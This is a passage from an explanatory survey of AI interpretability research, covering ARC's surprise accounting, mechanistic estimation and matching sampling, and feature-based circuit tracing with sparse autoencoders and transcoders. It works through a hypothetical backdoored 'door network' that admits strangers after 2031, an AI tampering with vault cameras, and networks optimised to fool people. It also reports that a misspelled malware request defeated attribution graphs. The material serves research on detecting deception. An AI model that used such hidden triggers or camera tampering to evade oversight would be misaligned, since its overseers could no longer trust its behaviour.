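Under surprise accounting, a table of all 256 answers counts as 256 bits, and so does a single node that contains the whole circuit and has to be run on every input. Both are as bad as having no explanation. The method therefore handles both trivial explanations, whereas a limit on length would exclude only the table and a ban on running the network would exclude only the single node.

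Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about proofs. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit can prove that it always outputs TRUE. They accepted this check as an explanation, but a bad one, because each of the 2ⁿ steps works out by coincidence, which makes the proof as surprising as the fact it proves. They suggested scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. They didn't think it was quite right, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others.

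ARC accepts a table as an explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network has stored the results of 256 coin flips, no explanation will have a lower total surprise than the table. If it has learned a rule that covers many of its answers, an explanation that uses the rule may well have a lower one.

But a researcher can't try every alternative, so ARC decides when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Optimisation is also measured in bits, and picking something that would turn up by chance once in 2ᵏ tries takes k bits. A random circuit of this shape would have all 23 coincidences about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries, so picking one that does takes 23 bits. ARC knew that nothing else was hidden in the circuit, barring a fluke, because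 it had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. When the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total is far higher, that suggests there is more to find.

This rule assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states the assumption as the no-coincidence principle, under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Its support comes mostly from mathematical experience. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75 per cent of the conjectures. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously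 because they had no formal standard for a valid argument.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the stopping rule to trained networks. The smallest of the three that it works through has ten parameters. It reads two numbers and reports which is the second largest, with about one error in 13,000. The difference between its two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, but the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ change from one region of inputs to another. ARC's explanation has these costs:

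- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in two other regions, where they agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹.

Steps that follow from algebra alone add nothing to the total. The explanation gives almost exactly the right error rate, so the second term is close to zero and the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used in training, and is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network. This is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

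Checking the regions one at a time would not work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain, which is the most optimisation that training can have supplied. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the number of bits by using approximate symmetries, and it believes it more or less fully understands the network. It did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters. The researchers worked out what several neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

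### Disputes over the count

In an overview of its research, ARC described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. One of them is how to count bits. A reader asked why noticing the OR gate should add exactly 1 bit. ARC replied that it had considered only circuits in which each gate is an AND or an OR with equal probability. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, so a researcher who started with all of them would count 4 bits. ARC calls the starting set a reference class. It admitted that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to formalizing the method.

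The choice of reference class can greatly change how many bits a black box adds to the total. Suppose a researcher's reference class includes only circuits whose two halves always disagree. The closed bottom half then adds no bits, because it does what every circuit in the class does. The assumption replaces the 256 bits for its record, leaving only the 1 bit for the final OR gate. Without a rule for choosing reference classes, a researcher can lower a black box's bit count by choosing a class that already assumes its behavior.

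Another reader thought the method sounded like the minimum description length principle, which prefers the theory that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. ARC agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the problems are different. Surprise accounting has to explain a given circuit, whereas minimum description length selects a model for a dataset. For the 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE.

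To calculate the second term in the total, how surprising a behaviour remains, a researcher needs a general procedure for making heuristic estimates. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that such a procedure should have, such as never contradicting a proof and not depending on the order in which it receives the arguments. They knew of no procedure with all six. Even the basic presumption can give impossible results. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. If nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z and it is presumed to be zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, but a square can't have a negative average. A better default in this case is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. For more complicated relationships, Christiano and colleagues did not know how to find a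 sensible default in a reasonable time. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* added another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Even a good estimator would be vulnerable to cherry-picking. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. The proof is valid, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has got worse. A person who chooses which facts to reveal can worsen the estimate on purpose, and Christiano and colleagues showed that letting an opponent reveal facts in reply doesn't always correct it. A program that searches for explanations could worsen the estimate by accident. ARC lists this among its open problems.

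### Measuring explanations and finding them

In 2024, ARC planned to automate the search. It would write a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to make the total surprise as low as possible. The tuning would probably have to happen while the network was training, so that the explanation could account for how optimisation had shaped the network, including any hidden backdoors.

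One reader asked how this would help with safety, when nobody knows in advance that a network never does anything dangerous. ARC suggested starting from a claim that samples can support, such as "the network misbehaves less than once in a million inputs", and finding the explanation with the lowest total surprise. That explanation might also cover cases outside the samples. Someone who knew only that the Boolean circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99 per cent of inputs would probably still find that the 23-bit explanation has the lowest total surprise, and would learn from it that the output is always TRUE.

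Dmitry Vaintrob admired the account of surprise but thought it left out the hardest part, which is how heuristic arguments would produce an interpretation of a system. Researchers can use the account to measure how much an interpretation explains, but only if they already have the interpretation and good assumptions about which parts of the system are independent. He asked, for example, which independence assumptions would suit the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image network, and said that ARC had not offered even a guess. He liked the research but objected to basing a whole programme for aligning AI on it.

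The Boolean circuit supports his view. ARC found the circuit's patterns by looking at a circuit it had built, and the score would have been little help in finding them. Noticing all 15 pairs of wires lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Noticing only the eight pairs in the first layer raises it from 107.25 to 115.25 bits, because the unexamined NOT gates in later layers remove the expected correlation. A search that kept only the changes that lowered the total would reject the first half of the correct explanation.

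Jacob Hilton, replying for ARC, said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and that his answer did not fully rebut it. He defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but agreed that ARC had sometimes committed to too specific a version. He also pointed to ARC's work on toy networks as a way to learn by applying the ideas. By 2026 that work had produced the explanations in *AlgZoo*, which ARC describes as relatively traditional interpretability and mainly a warm-up for an algorithmic approach. ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but it has increasingly turned to an easier test: whether an estimate derived from a network's structure is at least as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation.

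## The view that only facts about the data may stay unexplained

Surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for whatever it leaves out, but it doesn't determine which facts researchers may take as given. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, thought this was where ARC's plans were most likely to fail. If researchers may take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", he saw no clear way to stop them from also taking a network's good behaviour in tests as given.

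In 2025 ARC wanted to score how important each fact was to explain, rather than draw a line between the two cases. It also wanted a program that built up an explanation piece by piece with a fixed amount of compute. ARC hoped the program would explain everything that could hide deception before the compute ran out. Matolcsi called the problem of using the compute well "capacity allocation", and he did not think anyone knew how to solve it.

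### Harder cases than "Obama"

Suppose a network uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. But a program that gets a better score for finding the connection might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the network never learned, and never get to the deception. Matolcsi concluded that the score would have to depend on what the network itself knows. He wasn't sure this made sense. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "understands".

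Outside tools cause a different problem. A network that writes and runs Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, but the interpreter isn't in the weights. ARC answered at the time that an explanation should include as much about the tool as the network has learned. Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining why the network actually succeeds, rather than why it predicts that it will.

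He was also worried about explanations that rest on somebody's goals. Most people don't know who supplies a shop, but they expect to find food there because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. This explanation treats the staff as a black box with a purpose. In a world full of people and AI systems, there may be no other concise way to explain events. But in an example ARC often uses, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while cameras watch the diamond. The explanation "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very capable" predicts the camera picture equally well whether the AI is protecting the diamond or tampering with the cameras.

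### ARC's answer in 2026

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. The researcher agreed that this had been worrying, because nothing would then have stopped anyone from treating "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC has since dropped the idea and now holds that researchers should explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. They may take facts as given only when those facts come from data whose distribution nobody knows.

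A chess game between two programs is purely computational, because the rules and both players are fully specified. Suppose that losing its queen makes a chess network 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent. ARC thinks it should be possible to derive this figure from the programs and the rules, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. If ARC can't do this, it will have to count that as a failure, because it can no longer call the figure an empirical regularity.

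The new position also changes the purpose of an explanation. ARC now imagines an estimator, an algorithm that receives an explanation, a computing budget and a question about a network. ARC also calls the explanation advice. The advice can be empty if the weights are random, but it has to describe any structure that training has given them. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that advice of about the same size will be enough. The same advice should work for any typical question, although a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. The advice leaves out details that follow no pattern, and the estimator works through as many of them as its budget allows. ARC therefore thinks it no longer needs to decide which facts about a network deserve an explanation.

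ARC prefers the simplest facts about the data from which it can derive the network's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny share of the parameters represents it. The statement "this network always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the network itself. It could be a brute fact about the data only if something ran the network on each possible input and threw away the inputs on which it misbehaved. ARC doubts that any learning method would settle on such a hypothesis. Sometimes no simpler fact exists, as when the data are the values of a randomly chosen function. But ARC expects that any network capable of misalignment does interesting internal work, such as planning, and that its behaviour follows from that work.

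This preference doesn't settle the case of the apple and the Moon, because a law of gravity may well be simpler than a list of everything that falls. ARC's guideline is to learn roughly the same facts the network has learned, and ARC would count "the calculator gives the right answer" as one of them. ARC accepts that choosing which facts about the data to learn is still a capacity allocation problem, and that it has given this part of the plan less attention than the rest.

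Mike Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, argues that only facts about the data may stay unexplained, because gradient descent has optimised a network's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the rest of the world in that way, unless somebody has poisoned the data. For example, nobody can deduce how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, but it is safe to measure this by counting.

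Winer's reason applies to American politics and the Python interpreter, but not to the agents in Matolcsi's last case, which are other AI systems and people who want something from the network. ARC offers no guarantee in that case. If an aligned AI builds another AI, ARC expects both the humans and the first AI to be unsure whether the new one is aligned.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but his working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a researcher may not infer a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs. The rule also applies to parts of a network. If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the researcher may not assume that they do so in general. The same restriction applies to any complicated new object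 that the researcher derives from the weights and tests on 100 samples.

Under this view, a mechanistic prediction of the loss on other inputs can't use a causal scrubbing score, because the score is an average over sampled inputs. A description such as "B outputs 1 exactly when the badge is valid and the PIN is right" is acceptable if it follows from B's weights, but not if its only support is successful tests.

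Winer illustrates the rule with the prime-factor function, λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, a sampler checks m of them and divides the sum of their values by m. A mechanistic estimator divides the same sum by 2³⁰. Both may choose the m numbers at random. The sampler breaks the rule only by assuming that they are representative of the rest.

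The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are independent. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. The second was unproved when Winer wrote, and he remarked that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that running totals of λ stay roughly as small as those of coin flips, which is all this estimate needs from independence. ARC is willing to use the estimate without a proof. It holds that if such an assumption is false, some argument will show why, and researchers can add that argument to the advice.

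The rule allows researchers to learn from samples of the data, but not from samples of the network's behaviour. Winer considers inputs that follow a bell curve with known variance and unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1 and the network squares its input, so its average output is the square of the mean, plus 1. A researcher with T sampled inputs could run the network on all of them and average the results. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is 6/T. The researcher could instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, then square the estimate and add 1, which lowers the error to about 4/T.

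On the door network, the estimator has to work from unit C's weights, which make C output 0 for every year up to 2031 and a positive number afterwards, so nobody can use the log to justify ignoring C. But the estimate still depends on what the researcher has learned about the data, so the risk of laundering moves from the description of the network to the description of its inputs. If the learned fact is "the year is between 2020 and 2026", the estimate is that strangers never get in, but if it is "the year goes up by one every year", the estimate for 2032 is that everyone gets in.

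### Pieces that cannot coordinate

Winer argues that deception lies in the way a network's parts interact. He therefore calls it an extremely bad approach to analyse a network one neuron at a time on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive. He wants to break a network down into pieces that are harmless individually and can't combine to produce a bad result. In practice, he asks for the pieces to be simple and independent of one another.

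Simplicity isn't enough. For example, two units could replace unit C, each with an output of 0 until the end of 2031 and 0.3 from then on. The output has to exceed 0.5 to open the door to a stranger, so neither unit can open it alone, but together they add 0.6. A check of one unit at a time would pass both. Assuming that the units are independent would also be a mistake. If requests are spread evenly over the ten years from 2023 to 2032, each unit is on for a tenth of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 100 chance that both are on, but the true chance is 1 in 10. The estimator has to account for the fact that both units depend on the same year.

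Neurons in a real network are correlated in much the same way, so they aren't suitable pieces. Many of ARC's algorithms instead express an estimate as a combination of terms that look uncorrelated to a clever gambler with limited computing power. An undiscovered connection between the terms could still make the estimate wrong.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a standard for how good mechanistic estimates should be. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation of at most about the same length as the weights, that together meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

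- The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give on average.
- It is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator has to do as well as 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them.

This form of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the estimator a random question about the network and averages the error over all possible questions. If a question takes 50 bits to state, there are about 10¹⁵ possible questions, so an explanation with a trillion parameters is far too small to list all the answers.

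ARC uses an example to illustrate how a method could match sampling without generalising from samples. A circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so only 49 per cent of the time, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator doesn't have to run the circuit at all. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation contains only the fact that ten bits matter, and the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

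Those runs are oracle queries, so ARC's view allows them, provided that the estimator uses each result only for the combination it came from. If the estimator has time for only 512 combinations, it assumes that half of the rest give 1. Its answer will typically be off by about one percentage point, while an estimate from 512 random samples would be off by about two.

ARC expects a much larger advantage when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. In ARC's plan, one program would search for the inputs with the highest estimated chance of a catastrophe,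 while training would lower that chance. This would give some protection if the description of the data is too narrow to include 2032.

### Results on wide random networks

The most complete results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights are random, and the task is to use one particular network's weights to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

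They do this without running the network. Take a unit that computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a standard formula gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The algorithm describes these inputs with numbers called cumulants. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K, and drops the rest. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating between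 an exact step of the computation and a simplification that stops the description from growing exponentially.

For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only n/ε² if the required error is small enough, the number of layers is fixed, and each unit's response is a polynomial. They also tested it on networks with the more usual cut-off at zero. With 256 units per layer, it outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. For eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. One entry in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026 tried the approach on networks of the same width with 32 layers, where it also did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, ARC's programs are often slower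 than sampling because nobody has put much work into speeding them up.

The rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that its average output was the probability of some unlikely event. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, and its relative error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about two in a million. That many samples would usually include no such event, and an estimate based on them would on average be worse than a guess of zero.

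These results show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling in networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Such networks have no hidden goals, so the results do not yet apply to deception.

### What happens after training

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are part of the base case, since every network starts out that way. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a method for updating the advice each time training changes the weights.

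The difficulty is the cumulants that the algorithm drops, which are the remainder in ARC's own method. They are small in a wide random network, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that still dropped them would leave out part of what the network had learned. ARC hopes to use the advice to identify which ones to keep. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained.

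Nobody knows what form the advice should take. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe it completely, but to use this description, the estimator would have to repeat the training. Winer suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster. He says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to solve simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

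ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. Suppose somebody searches many random networks for the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure would suggest. The advice can include the claim that this network is an outlier, but not a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the claim. ARC is comfortable with this because it wants a program to write the advice while monitoring the network's training, and because the principle would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness in training. Until such a program exists, relying on unchecked advice is another way an explanation could miss important behaviour.

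Matolcsi raised the objection about capacity allocation in reply to a commenter who had defended ARC's earlier plan. The commenter had pointed out that gradient descent memorises "Obama" but compresses facts about falling fruit into something more general, without being told which facts to treat which way. The commenter argued that a good score for explanations might lead to the same choices, and that it would not treat deception as a brute fact, because deception comes from a network's own reasoning. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent can neglect whatever doesn't improve performance, but that a search for explanations would have to account for scheming even if scheming had no effect on performance, while ignoring countless other things that don't affect it either.

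ARC's new position avoids this objection by requiring the advice to cover all the structure that training created, whether or not it affects performance. This removes a choice nobody knew how to make, but it requires much more work. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond to ARC's update.

The line between the network and the data is also still untested. A commenter suggested replacing real data with inputs that another network generates, which would make the whole problem mathematical. But someone has to train the generator on real data, and then its behaviour needs explaining too. ARC wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, and expects that it could then test its treatment of real data fairly quickly.

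Matolcsi thinks ARC's ambitious plan has almost no chance of working. Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of working before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of networks very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within a year.

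## Explanations stated in terms of learned features

ARC doesn't yet have a method that works on trained language models. Most researchers who study such models take a less demanding approach and describe the computation as learned features acting on one another. On this view, a black box such as the error term is acceptable if the explanation displays it and the features account for most of the computation.

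### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from a large sample of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a small transformer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The autoencoder splits an activation x as follows:

x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + e(x).

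Here b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x. The autoencoder computes fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the entries of x, with negative results set to zero. The error, e(x), is the part of x left over. Training adjusts the directions and weights to minimise

‖e(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

The first term penalizes the error, and the second penalizes features for being active. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once, too many for a person to interpret.

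Because of the second term, an inexact reconstruction can also have a lower loss than an exact one. Suppose x = (3.1, 1.9), b = 0 and λ = 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two directions reproduce x exactly with strengths of 3.1 and 1.9, for a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The third direction alone, with a strength of 3.6, gives (2.88, 2.16). The squared error is about 0.12 and the penalty is 0.36, for a total of 0.48. Training therefore favors the single feature despite the error.

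Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training tokens (the words and word fragments it processes) but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. Among tokens that activate it strongly, the share is 98 per cent. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic script, and the one most similar to the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

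An explanation that cites the Arabic feature doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. The feature's value comes from an oracle query, which runs the network up to the relevant layer and applies the autoencoder. The explanation would be the same whether the feature depends only on the alphabet or also on grammar.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Each transformer layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total called the residual stream. An autoencoder can find features before and after an MLP, but a researcher has to trace the effects of a great many neurons to connect them.

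Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by imitating the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output. Its loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z's are its feature strengths. Each feature has one vector for detecting it in the input and another for writing it to the output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

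(strength of the earlier feature) × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector).

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second comes from the weights, so researchers can use it to study what activates a feature in general. For one GPT-2 feature, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would activate it most directly. The top five included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested a feature for eastern European surnames before anyone had looked at examples. This method shows part of the computation that an autoencoder leaves as a black box. But it shows the transcoder's computation, and the MLP may reach the same outputs in some other way.

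### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to explain how Anthropic's models choose a particular next token. They worked on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then a commercial product. The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.
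2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its activations.
3. Build a local replacement model, in which the transcoder takes the place of every MLP. Copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the recorded run, and add an error term to each MLP output to make up the difference from the recorded value.
4. Draw a graph with a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output. An edge's weight is the strength of the source multiplied by its direct effect on the target.
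5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
6. Label the remaining features by hand, group similar ones together, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

Step 3 makes the graph linear, so the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature might receive 1.2 from one earlier feature, 0.5 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is then 2.1, and it is active if that exceeds its threshold.

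In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these promote "DAG". Reversing the sign of each group of word features weakened the features for the corresponding letter, as expected from the graph.

### What the graph takes from the real run

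Without the corrections in step 3, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Adding the corrections makes the two models agree exactly, but this is not evidence for the explanation. Any transcoder would give the same agreement, even one that always output zero, because the error nodes would supply everything. Redwood used the same residual rewrite but then swapped the residuals between inputs, whereas an attribution graph keeps the original ones. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the local replacement model therefore behaves like the original only on the prompt it was built for.

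Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the error nodes matter. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the most influential nodes does not come from errors. In one graph the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also uses both scores, to evaluate a new way of dividing a fixed number of active features among the layers. The new method raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 over a version with a separate allowance for each layer.

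An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace it back to the prompt. In one test, Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and did worst on unusual text, which safety researchers might most want explained.

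An error node at least shows that something is missing. Suppose a dictionary for the door network were trained only on the log. Unit C was always 0 there, so the dictionary would have no feature for it, and C would not appear in the graph for any logged request. The graph for a stranger's request in 2032 would show an error node causing the door to open. The researcher would learn that the explanation had failed only after the door had opened.

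Error nodes are also avoidable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the model's own neurons as nodes and finds that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. A graph with every neuron has a replacement score of 1 but is very large. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not.

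The attention patterns are a larger omission. They specify how much each token draws on each earlier one. The graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that token. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

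The normalisation factors are numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a steady scale. In the original model, changing one feature can change a factor and so rescale all the other features, but the graph keeps the factors fixed. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. They suspect the fixed factors are one reason the sizes of the effects diverge so much.

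The graph also normally leaves out inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what kept those declining features off, but they are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

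### Opening the attention patterns

A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying the query by that token's key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. For example, two query features and three key features produce six terms, plus further terms for the biases and errors. The researchers list the largest terms and record how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

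For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. Adding that feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

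Parts of the attention pattern are still black boxes. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a high score for one token doesn't explain why the others received less, and the method has no automatic way to find the reasons. Kamath and colleagues also had to replace the transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream, because the alternatives they tried produced graphs dominated by error nodes. This makes the MLPs partly opaque, since the steps through them are no longer linear and an edge may apply only to the prompt at hand.

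Other researchers replace the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a substitute that has many more heads than the original layer but uses only a few for each token. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines these heads with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including the pairs of features that direct each head.

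Researchers can also change the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that set most of GPT-2's attention connections to zero. Accounting for 90 per cent of a typical edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting explanation describes the retrained network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know about the original.

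### Features as compression

One argument for accepting these gaps is that features give a much shorter description of what a network is doing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between dictionaries by description length, the number of bits it takes to send the activations to someone else. If L features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, a message needs at most about

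L × (B + log₂ D) bits,

because it has to identify each active feature and give its strength. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, L = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, which comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

The receiver also needs the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 directions take about 134 million bits. The saving exceeds this after roughly 34,000 tokens, and a language model processes far more text than that.

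Description length also penalises dictionaries that are too sparse. Suppose two properties, such as "red" and "triangle", each occur in 10 per cent of inputs, independently. A dictionary could have a feature for each property, or three features for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle". On average, 0.19 features are active in the three-feature dictionary and 0.20 in the two-feature one, so a rule that rewards sparsity would select the three. But the three take 0.95 bits per input to send, and the two take 0.94. If the properties nearly always occur together, in 9 per cent of inputs, the three features take only 0.60 bits, while the two still take 0.94. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions used pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries tended to memorise whole digits.

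Unlike surprise accounting, the 1,405 bits include none for the autoencoder's error, which was 7 per cent of the variance in the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues admitted that this was slightly unfair to the alternatives. In their experiments on digits, they compared only dictionaries with equal error. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data. They gave up on this measure because it didn't generally match how interpretable the features seemed. A dictionary with hundreds of active features and a small error could score better than a sparser one with a larger error.

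### Features as handles and as cases

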